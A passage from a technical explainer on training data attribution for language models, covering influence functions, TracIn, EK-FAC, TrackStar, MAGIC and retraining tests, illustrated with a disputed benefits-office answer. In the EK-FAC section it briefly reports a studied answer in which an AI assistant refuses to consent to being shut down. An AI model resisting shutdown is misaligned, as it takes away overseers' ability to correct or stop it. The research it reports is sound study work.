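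MinHash, which compares texts by the short word sequences they share, never found more than 0.5 per cent of the sources. It measures how much two whole texts overlap, and a short answer overlaps very little with a long article even if the article contains it word for word. OLMoTrace wouldn't necessarily do as badly, but *DataDignity* tested neither OLMoTrace nor BM25.

Much of the information that identified the source came from the question. On Llama 3.1 8B, one embedding method found the source for 28.9 per cent of plainly asked questions when given both the question and the answer, but for only 3.7 per cent when given the answer alone. It therefore helps to include the question when searching for a source, as OLMoTrace does when it ranks documents.

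These scores would probably be much lower in a real investigation. FakeWiki has a few thousand articles and their variants, while OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents. ScoringModel also needs training examples with known sources, which nobody has for an ordinary model. The test also counts a paraphrase as correct whether or not the model learned the fact from that version, so it measures whether a document supports the answer more than whether it influenced the answer.

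### Reading a match in the benefits answer

Before looking at any training document, the investigator should compare each highlighted span with the saved context. "21 days from the date of the decision" is in the policy file, and probably also in thousands of web pages about parking fines and planning appeals. The investigator can learn far more about where this statement came from by removing the file and running the model again than by examining those pages.

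If a span is not in the context, the investigator needs to know how long and unusual its wording is, how many documents contain it, and whether those documents copy one another. According to Cooper and colleagues, researchers usually require at least 50 matching tokens as evidence of memorisation. Each statement in the benefits answer is shorter than that, so even a complete match would not show that the model had memorised it.

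Next, the investigator should read the text around the match to see whether it makes the same claim about the same thing. If it does, the document supports the statement. If exact search finds nothing, the investigator can try other wordings, such as "two weeks" or "a fortnight" for "ten working days", and search for key terms together.

| Statement | What the search would probably find | What the investigator can conclude |
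|---|---|---|
| She has 21 days to ask for a review | The same phrase on pages about other decisions | Nothing new; the policy file is the likely source |
| Housing support is means-tested, so savings count | Many pages making the same point in different words | The training data supports the statement, but no single page is its source |
| Most reviews take about ten working days | "Most reviews take" and "ten working days" on unrelated pages | The words are common, and no document found supports the claim |

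The third conclusion needs careful wording in the case file, because the search may have missed a paraphrase. An accurate entry would be: "The phrase 'ten working days' occurs in the training data in documents about other subjects. Searches for this office's name with 'review' and 'working days', 'two weeks' or 'fortnight' found no document that gives a review time." The entry should also give the search date and the exact datasets searched, so that someone else can repeat the search.

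## Estimating which training documents influenced the answer

A search of the training data can find pages that support the means-testing statement, but it can't show whether any of them changed the answer. To find out exactly, the developer would have to train the model again without a given page and compare the two answers. Training data attribution is an attempt to estimate the page's effect without retraining.

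### Why retraining is out of reach

Testing each of OLMo 2 32B's training documents this way would take 3.2 billion training runs. A single pretraining run costs millions of dollars, according to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023).

Even one retraining would be hard to interpret. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the documents in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) therefore distinguishes how removing a document would change the answer on average, over many new models, from how it would have changed this particular model, with the starting weights and the order held fixed. A claimant with a complaint wants to know about the particular model that wrote her letter.

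### The influence function

Statisticians avoid retraining by treating removal as a gradual change. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on document z, which is minus the log-probability that a model with weights θ gives its text. Training looks for the weights that make J(θ), the average loss over all N documents, as small as possible. Now put a little extra emphasis, ε, on one document m, so that training minimises:

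J(θ) + ε × L(m, θ)

At ε = 0 this is ordinary training. At ε = −1/N, document m drops out of the average, which amounts to removing it.

At the best weights, the slope of this quantity is zero. As ε moves away from 0, the weights have to shift just enough to keep it there:

H × (shift in θ per unit of ε) + ∇L(m, θ) = 0

The second term, ∇L(m, θ), is the training gradient. It is a list with one number per weight, giving how fast the loss on m rises as that weight increases. H is the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the average loss J. It is a table of how fast each slope of J changes as each weight moves. Solving for the shift gives −H⁻¹ ∇L(m, θ), where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H.

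An investigator wants the change in the answer, so the last ingredient is the query gradient, ∇f, where f is the answer's log-probability. Multiplying the three parts gives the influence function:

influence of m on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(m, θ)

Setting ε to −1/N turns this into an estimate of what removal would do:

change in f without m ≈ (1/N) × ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(m, θ)

The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. Removing one document barely shifts a weight if the average loss curves sharply, because moving that weight would make the model worse at many other documents. The removal can shift the weight a long way if the loss is nearly flat.

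A model with a single weight shows how good the estimate is. Suppose it learns one number by minimising the average squared error on the data 1, 2 and 9. It learns their mean, 4. We want to know what happens to that number without the 9, so f is θ itself and the query gradient is 1. The squared error on 9 has a gradient of 2 × (4 − 9) = −10, and the curvature of the average error is 2:

change ≈ 1/3 × 1 × 1/2 × (−10) = −1.67

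The estimate is therefore 2.33, but a model retrained on 1 and 2 learns 1.5. The estimate is off because the formula uses the curvature with the 9 still in the data. Each number contributes 2/3 to the curvature, so removing the 9 lowers it from 2 to 4/3. Dividing by 4/3 instead of 2 gives a change of −2.5, which matches retraining.

In this example, the estimated effect of removing one number is always (N − 1)/N of the true change, which is two-thirds for three numbers and 99.9 per cent for a thousand. This error hardly matters for one document among billions, but it can matter a great deal for groups. The estimates for removing 1 and 2 are +1 and +0.67. Adding them to the original mean gives 5.67 for a model trained on the 9 alone, but the true figure is 9. Adding up the scores of thousands of pages on means-testing could similarly understate their joint effect if those pages supply most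 of the curvature that matters for that fact.

The formula's assumptions also fail for language models. Grosse and colleagues explain that the formula requires training to have reached a single best set of weights. Large models have many equally good sets, and developers stop training before reaching any of them, so the Hessian may have no inverse. They instead use a related matrix with a small constant added, which always has an inverse. They then estimate how the weights would shift if training emphasised the document slightly more while staying close to the finished model. They did not test how well this estimate matches the result of retraining.

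### TracIn: comparing gradients

An 8-billion-weight model has a Hessian with 64 billion billion entries, so every method for large models has to simplify it or do without it. TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, does without. It starts from a single training step on document m, which moves the weights by −η ∇L(m, θ), where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. To a first approximation, the loss on the answer changes by:

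−η × ∇L(answer, θ) · ∇L(m, θ)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If a model has two weights and the gradients are (3, 1) and (2, −1), the product is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. With a learning rate of 0.01, the step lowers the loss on the answer by about 0.05. TracIn adds up these products over several checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training.

The method is simple, but it ignores how the rest of the training data affects each weight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make it less accurate, and *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) points out that it can overestimate the influence of documents with unusually large gradients. When Grosse and colleagues ranked documents by gradient products at a single checkpoint, the top results had no noticeable relationship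 to the question.

### EK-FAC: approximating the curvature

Grosse and colleagues kept the curvature but simplified it. They treated each layer of the model separately and replaced its curvature matrix with two much smaller ones, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. The Kronecker product of these two matrices, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, approximates the layer's full matrix.

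A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights, so its full curvature matrix has about 4.5 quadrillion entries. The two small matrices have 285 million entries in total, and a computer can invert them separately. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) takes the main directions of curvature from the small matrices, then remeasures the curvature along each direction.

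The computer also saves work by multiplying the query gradient by the inverse curvature once, then comparing the result with each training gradient. But computing a gradient for every training document still takes as much computation as pretraining. To avoid this, Grosse and colleagues tried using keyword search to pick 10,000 candidates, though this favours documents that share words with the question. They also scanned a sample of at least 10 million sequences, each 512 tokens long, and compared each sequence's gradient with those of many questions at once.

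They applied this method to four models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights. In one test answer, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the training sequences ranked most influential only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest, the top-ranked sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. A keyword search for the assistant's wording could easily have missed that scene.

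No single training sequence accounted for an answer. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of a sequence to the training data would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. For the eight questions with plotted scores, no sequence scored above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare.

Scores also fell almost to zero when the key phrases appeared in a document in the opposite order from the question and answer. A page that mentions savings before housing support might therefore score almost zero for the means-testing statement.

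To apply EK-FAC to models of this size, Grosse and colleagues covered only the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a model's weights, and left out the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that the same omission lowered EK-FAC's accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52 in a test on a very small language model. Grosse and colleagues also examined only pretrained models, so their scores help explain why the model could give an answer, but not why the finished assistant preferred it. The 2025 paper extends EK-FAC to models fine-tuned after pretraining.

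### TrackStar: documents that state a fact and documents that move the prediction

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, managed to search a model's entire pretraining data. They trained an 8-billion-weight model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages with 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, processes each passage's gradient in four steps:

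1. It divides each entry by the typical size of the gradient for that weight, so that a few extreme weights don't dominate.
2. It compresses the 8 billion entries to 65,536 by random projection, which roughly preserves the similarities between gradients.
3. It applies an approximate curvature correction, which also plays down whatever the test questions have in common, such as their template.
4. It scales the result to length 1, so that long passages with large gradients don't win automatically.

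The score is the dot product of the processed gradients of the passage and the answer. TrackStar stores each passage's processed gradient in an index and reuses it for every later question. The index takes up 87 terabytes, and uncompressed gradients would take up more than 100,000 times as much.

To test the method, Chang and colleagues used 5,415 facts in the form "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA". They searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences annotated with the facts they state, and then all of C4, where another model judged whether a document stated the fact. For each method they measured how often a document stating the fact appeared in the top ten. They then trained the finished model for one step on each top-ten document and measured how much the right answer's probability rose.

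| Searched text | Method | Fact stated in top ten | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | Sentences known to state the fact | – | 0.52% |
| | BM25 keyword search | 77.3% | 0.41% |
| | Gecko (search by meaning) | 79.4% | 0.31% |
| | TRAK (an earlier gradient method) | 0.1% | −0.02% |
| | TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90% |
| All of C4 | BM25 keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83% |
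| | Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| | Gradient product, without steps 3 and 4 | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| | TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Ordinary search was much better than TrackStar at finding documents that state a fact, but the documents TrackStar chose changed the model's prediction more than twice as much. They also changed it more than sentences known to state the fact. TRAK had done reasonably well when each question had only 300 distracting candidates, so success in a small test is weak evidence that a method will work when searching millions.

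Chang and colleagues' examples show what else can influence a prediction. For the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. For "Disneyland is named after Walt Disney", the top passage was about Gerlaw City, named after Robert Gerlaw, and had the same sentence pattern. For Alemayehu Shumye's death in Addis Ababa, the top passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu. Some results were noise, such as a gaming podcast returned for the founding of Cadillac in Detroit.

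The size of the gap depends partly on the test, which adds a document to a trained model, whereas the original question was about removing one before training. A plain statement of a fact has little effect on a model that has already learned it. When the model's answer was wrong, the Wikipedia sentences stating the fact raised the right answer's probability by 1.10 per cent, compared with 1.42 per cent for the text TrackStar selected. When the model's answer was already right, the increases were 0.32 and 0.69 per cent. The gap also seems to narrow in better models, because TrackStar's top results stated the fact more often as the models grew and were trained on more text.

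TrackStar found fewer documents stating a fact when the fact was among the most common. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learns such facts early, so their gradients are small by the end of training. The list for the means-testing statement could therefore be missing the pages from which the model learned about means-testing.

The answer "ten working days" is more like the 1,592 facts that the model got wrong. For 28.5 per cent of those answers, TrackStar found a passage that stated what the model had said, often because the model's answer was also correct. Ricky Gervais, for instance, is an actor as well as a comedian. More often, the passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model guessed. If the top results for "ten working days" were pages about other offices' deadlines, that would be some evidence that the model guessed there too.

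### SOURCE and MAGIC: following the training run

The methods so far look at the finished model or at a few checkpoints. Others follow a document's effect through the rest of training. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the formula for a document used at step s of a run that ends at step T:

effect on loss ≈ η(s) × ∇L(answer, θ(T)) · [product of (I − η(t) H(t)) over all later steps t] × ∇L(m, θ(s))

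Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. Each bracketed term describes how a later step alters the shift the document caused. With a single weight and η × H equal to 0.1, every later step removes a tenth of the remaining shift, so about 35 per cent of the original shift is left after ten steps. The formula doesn't assume that training reached an optimal set of weights.

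SOURCE, a method from 2024, approximates this calculation, while MAGIC carries it out exactly. To use MAGIC, the developer fixes the starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice. A program called REPLAY then works backwards from the answer through every training step and adds up the effect of each document's emphasis. A single pass scores every training document for that answer.

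Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, an open model with 2 billion weights, on example instructions, and removed random 1 per cent portions of the data. MAGIC's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the results of retraining, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing.

MAGIC calculates the exact slope at the full training set, but not the exact effect of removing data. For the data 1, 2 and 9, it would still predict 2.33, and its accuracy fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20 per cent. It also needs a training procedure in which small changes in emphasis have smoothly varying effects, so standard procedures often have to be adapted. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports adapting them for models with up to 2 billion weights.

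Tracing each answer takes three to five times as much compute as the training. That may be practical for a supplier that fine-tuned its assistant on a few thousand letters and wants to know which one a phrase came from, but it is hardly practical for pretraining. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) spreads the compute over many answers by tracing weighted mixtures of them, which doesn't help an investigator with only one disputed answer. With 100 passes for 500 answers, the correlation with retraining was 0.55, compared with 0.995 for a separate pass per answer.

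Most approximate methods also assume that training used plain gradient steps, but developers now mostly use AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight and carries over momentum from earlier steps. Deng and colleagues adjusted the formula for AdamW, which roughly doubled its agreement with training reruns on a 1-billion-weight Llama model. The remaining error grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps after the document, so estimates are least reliable for documents used early in a long run.

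### Training towards and away from the answer

If a small training step on a document makes an answer more likely, a small step on the answer makes the document more likely by about the same amount, because the product of their gradients is the same in either order. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) uses this symmetry to avoid computing a gradient for every document.

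Their method, DABGO, makes two copies of the finished model. It trains one for ten steps to make the answer more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely, limiting changes to weights that matter for the rest of the data. It then measures the loss of every training passage under both copies:

score of m = | L(m, copy trained towards) − L(m, copy trained away) |

If a passage has a loss of 2.9 under the first copy and 3.4 under the second, it scores 0.5. A passage with nearly the same loss under both scores close to zero. Because the formula ignores the sign, a passage that made the answer less likely can also score high.

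Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on small models trained on Wikipedia summaries and on books. After one training step on each method's top ten passages, the probability of the generated Wikipedia text changed by an average of 78 per cent for DABGO, 57 per cent for BM25, and 9 per cent for both TrackStar and random passages. For four texts from the book model, they also retrained without each method's top passages, and the loss rose most when DABGO's were removed.

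TrackStar did poorly here but well in Chang and colleagues' tests. Berdoz and colleagues left out its adjustment for what the questions have in common, used much smaller models, and counted changes in either direction. A method's ranking in one study may not hold for another model. DABGO also has to run both copies over the entire training data for each answer, which its developers call impractical for industrial models.

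### Practical choices

The first step is to choose how much text to score at a time. Grosse and colleagues scored sequences of 512 tokens, while Chang and colleagues scored passages of up to 2,048. In a long passage, it can be hard to tell which sentence mattered, and many repetitions of a loosely relevant phrase can add up to a high score. For facts that appear in many documents, whole datasets may be a better unit, and developers can act on them more easily.

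Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, avoid estimation by training a model to name the dataset its answer came from. With five very different datasets, the model was right about 96 per cent of the time. However, a separate classifier given only the text did slightly better, so a correct label does not show that the dataset influenced the answer.

A sample of the training data may be enough to show what kinds of documents mattered, but it will probably miss any particular page. For example, a sample of ten million 512-token sequences is less than 0.1 per cent of the largest Olmo 3 pretraining set. To look for one page about the benefits office, the investigator should first search the full data for candidates and then score them, though the search may miss documents that use different words.

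If the developer has released checkpoints, scoring documents at several of them helps trace facts the model learned early. Storing compressed gradients in an index makes sense for an auditor who expects many questions, since each new question then needs only a search. For one disputed answer and a few thousand candidate documents, computing the gradients as needed is simpler.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, compare their own software library with three others:

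| Library | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Kronfluence | EK-FAC, with scores for individual tokens | Doesn't compress or reuse training gradients |
| LogIX | Compressed gradients that later questions can reuse | Supports fewer ways of dividing a model among GPUs |
| Bergson | A store of full or compressed gradients | Only partly customisable |
| dattri-LLM | TracIn, EK-FAC and the AdamW correction, among others | New, with speed tests only from its developers |

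The dattri-LLM library ran several methods on models of up to 110 billion weights with four high-end GPUs, at an average of 3.2 times the speed of the fastest competing library. Each speed test covered only 512 training sequences, so the results show that a large model fits on such hardware but don't show that searching its pretraining data would take little compute.

For the benefits answer, the investigator should score each statement separately, with the saved context in place, and add several hundred random documents to the candidates. Every method ranks some document first, even for the 21-day figure, which came from the uploaded policy. If the top candidates score no higher than the highest-scoring random document, the investigator should record in the case file that the method found no influential document.

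## Testing whether an influence estimate is right

Suppose one web page about savings and housing support scores well above every random document for the means-testing statement. The model may have learned the rule from that page, or the page may score high because it shares something else with the statement, such as the words "housing support". Researchers can't tell which from the score alone. But an influence score predicts what would happen with different training data, so they can test it by changing the data, training the model again and comparing the results. This is practical with small models.

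### Removing the evidence and training again

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, chose properties that a model can learn, such as a rule of grammar or a fact. For each property, they trained one model on all the text and another on only the sentences without the property. If the second model failed where the first succeeded, removing those sentences had caused the failure. They then calculated influence scores on the first model and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences were among those removed.

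The models were versions of GPT-2, a 2019 design, trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The grammar tests used pairs of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

The removal worked for most of the rules. The largest model scored 86 per cent on words like "anymore", which need a negative, and 54 per cent when trained without the relevant sentences. The exception was the rule that allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars". Models learn that rule easily, and the filter probably missed some examples of it.

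To rank the training sentences, Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted each sentence's influence on the incorrect test sentence from its influence on the correct one. The effects of shared words such as "boy" and "hurt" then mostly cancel out. They scored a sample of five million sentences with three influence methods and compared the results with BM25, the keyword score:

| What the model had learned | Share of the top ten from the removed set, best influence method | BM25 |
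|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | Up to 86% | Lower |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Lower |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, from a collection of openly licensed text | At most 35% | Lower |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | At most 26% | Lower |

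Keyword search (BM25) did perfectly on "himself" because that word is enough to identify the relevant sentences. Its poor result on facts comes partly from the subtraction. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 favored any sentence that mentions France. It did much better when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

An investigator would usually have to rank by a single statement too, because the subtraction requires a matching false statement and someone who knows which of the two is true. The influence methods gave similar rankings for facts with or without the subtraction, but they needed it for "himself" and "anymore".

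### What the top results for a fact contain

Facts were also harder to remove. Sindlinger and colleagues tested facts whose two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, appeared together in at least ten training sentences. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of 3,221 such facts (20.5 per cent). The researchers removed every sentence they could find that contained both names. If a name had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also removed the sentences that contained it without the other name. The retrained model lost only 261 of the facts.

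The model still got most of the facts right after the obvious evidence for them was removed. The filter may have missed some ways of writing the names, or the model may have inferred the answers from related facts. Some answers even improved. With Warsaw filtered out, for example, the model correctly chose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic, which it had previously gotten wrong.

The researchers examined the ten sentences that K-FAC, a slightly simpler version of EK-FAC, ranked highest for the facts that the Wikipedia model did lose. Only 19 per cent contained both names in the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66 per cent contained just one. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22 per cent, and most of these also named one of the places or people. The scoring scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a name a lot of weight in a very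 short text.

This result is weaker evidence against the method than it seems. The researchers counted only sentences with both names as correct, although their filter had also removed many sentences with only one, so some of the apparent misses may have helped teach the model the fact. In the grammar tests, too, many of the sentences outside the removed set were relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain "himself", but it could still help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Even when the method works, the top result often won't state the disputed claim.

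The same difficulty occurs in larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Ruis and colleagues (2025), who applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion weights and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

If an answer requires reasoning, there may be no document that states it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tracing work in which answers to knowledge questions depended on something like memorisation, and those to reasoning questions on something like generalisation. A page that counts 30 days from a date in June could help a model calculate the claimant's deadline of 24 March, even though it contains neither her start date nor her deadline. A test that checks whether the top-ranked documents contain the answer would wrongly count that page as a failure.

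### Why methods disagree

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 attribution methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The methods use gradients, the model's internal activity, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately in their rankings of the training data, while those that used different kinds agreed little, to a degree that varied by task.

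Earlier studies had nevertheless found that different kinds of method did about equally well in practical tests. To find out why, Schoenegger and Roth drew 2,000 random pairs of documents for each test answer and checked whether one method's scores predicted which document in each pair another method ranked higher. They conclude that two methods can order many pairs the same way and still produce different full rankings.

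Two gradient methods that pick the same page do not provide two independent pieces of evidence. Agreement between a gradient method and keyword search is stronger evidence, although both may be responding to the same words.

Small choices within one method can also change its results. Yu and colleagues, who had shown that repeated facts are hard to trace, added training documents that copied the test question's format but covered a different subject. TRAK then found almost none of the right documents, even when only one document taught each fact.

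Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss from which methods calculate their gradients. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to a token. They compared it with the negative log-odds, −log[p / (1 − p)]. The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

usual gradient = (1 − p) × log-odds gradient

When the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, the usual gradient is only a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. So if the model already predicts a fact confidently, the words that state it add almost nothing to the document's score. Methods then average the scores of all the tokens in a document, so a few important tokens can have little effect on the average when hundreds of others are irrelevant.

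In one test with 50 imitation documents per fact, a simple gradient product found 1 per cent of the right documents. Counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised this to 30 per cent. Switching to log-odds alone raised it to 35 per cent, and making both changes raised it to 100 per cent.

That perfect score comes from invented functions with invented names, which are far easier to separate than thousands of pages on welfare. But log-odds also helped on an outside test with real facts, where it improved the results of retraining by up to 4.9 times. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives the loss and the method for combining token scores.

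### What happens when researchers act on the scores

The most direct check is to remove the top-ranked examples and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* with four open models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their influence on whether a model declines to answer questions that have no known answer. They then deleted the top or bottom 2.5 per cent of the ranked examples, or doubled their weight, and retrained the models.

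The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some were opposite to the prediction. But when Luo and colleagues kept the same questions and rewrote the replies, the models changed as intended. Replies that declined to answer made the models decline more often, and replies that attempted an answer made them decline less often. Rewriting random examples had much less effect. The scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, but they didn't reliably predict the effect of removing an example, which is what an investigator wants to know.

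Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, had more success with removal. They trained five small models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and ranked the sentences by their influence on 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained with the same starting weights and data order.

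Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for all 15 phenomena in all five models, and the extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences chosen by keyword search had less effect. The losses were also specific, since removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing those for another phenomenon lowered it by only 0.3 points.

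The Yale models learned their grammar from the text that the researchers changed, while Luo and colleagues started with models that had already finished pretraining. This may explain part of the difference between the two studies. The Yale result confirms only that the 60,000 sentences mattered as a group, so any one of them might have had no effect.

Matlin and colleagues argue that developers should judge attribution by whether it improves their decisions about training data. A developer would use the scores to form a hypothesis about which kind of text helps, then test it on new data against ways of choosing text that need less computation, with the same total computation for each approach. They write that their argument fails if those simpler methods do as well.

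Their main example is work by Coalson and colleagues (2025) on toxic language. Deleting the 10 per cent of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10 per cent. Deleting half reduced it by 33 per cent but made the model worse at ordinary text. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common words and odd tokens in harmless text. Once Coalson and colleagues separated the toxic passages from the rest, they could discourage the model from learning roughly 2 per cent of the tokens, which cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten.

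This is a sensible standard for a developer, who can see whether the next model is better, but it doesn't show what a caseworker's assistant learned from a particular page. Matlin and colleagues point out that the examples that most influenced a model may not be the most useful for its future training. A method could pass their test and still be wrong about who or what was responsible for an old answer.

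### Retraining also gives varying results

So far, retraining has served as the standard for judging the scores, but chance affects the result of each training run too.

Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the log-probability of the means-testing statement has a standard deviation of 0.2 across retrained models, and removing one page lowers it by 0.01 on average. Comparing one model trained with the page and one trained without it would mostly measure chance. The standard error of the difference between two averages of n runs each is:

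0.2 × √(2 / n)

To bring this down to 0.005, half the size of the effect, a developer would need 3,200 training runs with the page and another 3,200 without it.

The estimates meant to replace retraining also vary. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TRAK and TracIn all gave inconsistent scores when the researchers shuffled the training data. A page could therefore rank first for one model and much lower for another trained on the same text. Sindlinger and colleagues trained only once for each dataset, so their percentages might change somewhat with another run.

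*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting how a document changes the whole range of models that training could produce. An average can hide such a change. Suppose every model retrained without a certain page gives "ten" a probability of 50 per cent in the sentence about review times. If half the models trained with the page give it 90 per cent and the other half 10 per cent, the average is still 50 per cent, even though the page has made a large difference to each model.

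*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) recommends distinguishing the quantity one wants to know from the formula used to approximate it. An average over thousands of retrained models could be perfectly accurate and still be wrong for the particular model that wrote the claimant's letter.

### Attribution decay

All these tests assume that a model's output can be attributed to particular training examples. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, argue that this is often false for diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

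Researchers at MIT built each generator as an ensemble of separate diffusion models, averaging their predictions at every step. Each model trained on a different selection of images. To find out what the ensemble would have produced without a particular image, the researchers switched off every model that had trained on it and started again from the same noise. The remaining models had not trained on the image, so the method needs neither retraining nor an approximate formula.

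The method works only if every other image still has an effect through at least one remaining member after the members assigned to one image are switched off. With four members and each image assigned to two of them, there are six possible pairs. If image A goes to members 1 and 2, and image B to members 1 and 3, switching off 1 and 2 removes A completely, while B still has an effect through member 3. With 20 members and each image assigned to ten, there are 184,756 possible combinations.

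Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. For each generated image, they removed each part of the training data in turn and recorded the largest change that any removal caused. In 16 ensembles they removed one image at a time, in six all the images of one person, and in two everything by one artist.

The largest change to an image from removing training data became smaller as the training set grew, a pattern called attribution decay. This was true of changes in both the pixels and the content of the images. One ensemble, trained on 1,336 artworks, produced an image that most resembled a fifteenth-century painting attributed to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing all of Campin's work changed the image considerably. Another ensemble, trained on 50,000 artworks, produced an image that most resembled a landscape by Thomas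 Jones, but removing all of Jones's work hardly changed it. So a close resemblance is weaker evidence of influence when the training set is large.

Removing one image could have less effect in a larger training set simply because the image is a smaller share of the total. To test this, Dai and Gifford divided a collection of handwritten digits into 96 parts and removed one part at a time, so that the share removed stayed constant. The effect of removing a part still shrank as the training set grew.

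They also checked the ensembles against ordinary retraining. They trained 1,282 separate models: one on a full set of 256 digits, one on a full set of 1,024, and one for each digit left out of either set. Again, removing a digit mattered less in the larger set. This is good evidence that the ensemble design did not create the effect, but it covers only very small training sets. The evidence for larger training sets comes from the ensembles alone.

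Dai and Gifford conclude that finding the responsible part of the training data is "practically impossible" for current image generators. Some of these models train on around a billion images, about 6,000 times as many as the largest set in the study, so the conclusion depends on the trend continuing far beyond the sizes tested. It also has exceptions, since large models still produce near-copies of training images about once in a million outputs. In most cases, removing training data did change the output slightly. Of 3,731 generated black-and-white digits, only 14 stayed exactly the same whatever the researchers removed.

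Nobody has yet shown whether language models behave the same way. Dai and Gifford suggest that decay happens because large collections contain the same features many times. If they are right, decay should affect other kinds of model too, and removing duplicates from the training data might make outputs easier to trace. Sindlinger and colleagues found that models kept most facts without the obvious sentences in their training data, which fits this explanation but doesn't test it.

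### When the group matters and the document doesn't

According to MIT, Zheng Dai argues that if removing any single piece of data doesn't change the output, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any of the pieces. That is reasonable for single pieces, but pieces that make no difference on their own can still account for an output together, as the many texts on means-testing do.

Dai accepts part of this. In Yavuz (2026), *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, he says that the model would not exist if every artwork were taken out. He adds that a generator trained without David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash* could still produce something similar if the training data contained traces of it, such as parodies or photographs with the painting in the background. Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, a commentary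 by an image-licensing specialist, makes the stronger claim that removing a file does not remove the work, which survives in other copies.

This reply is strong, and it applies directly to official text. If 40 advice sites had copied the benefits office's old policy from its website, removing the office's page from the training data might not change the model's answer, even though the office was the original source of the wording. A test that removes one page can't establish where the wording originated, but a search for copies and their dates might.

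Dai and Gifford acknowledge that their results don't rule out tracing an output to a larger group. They point out that many attribution methods do well in tests because those tests remove large amounts of influential data at once. But they also found that all the images by one artist can be too small a group. *GUDA* estimates the effect of larger groups, such as a style or a type of object, by briefly training an image model further so that it forgets the group.

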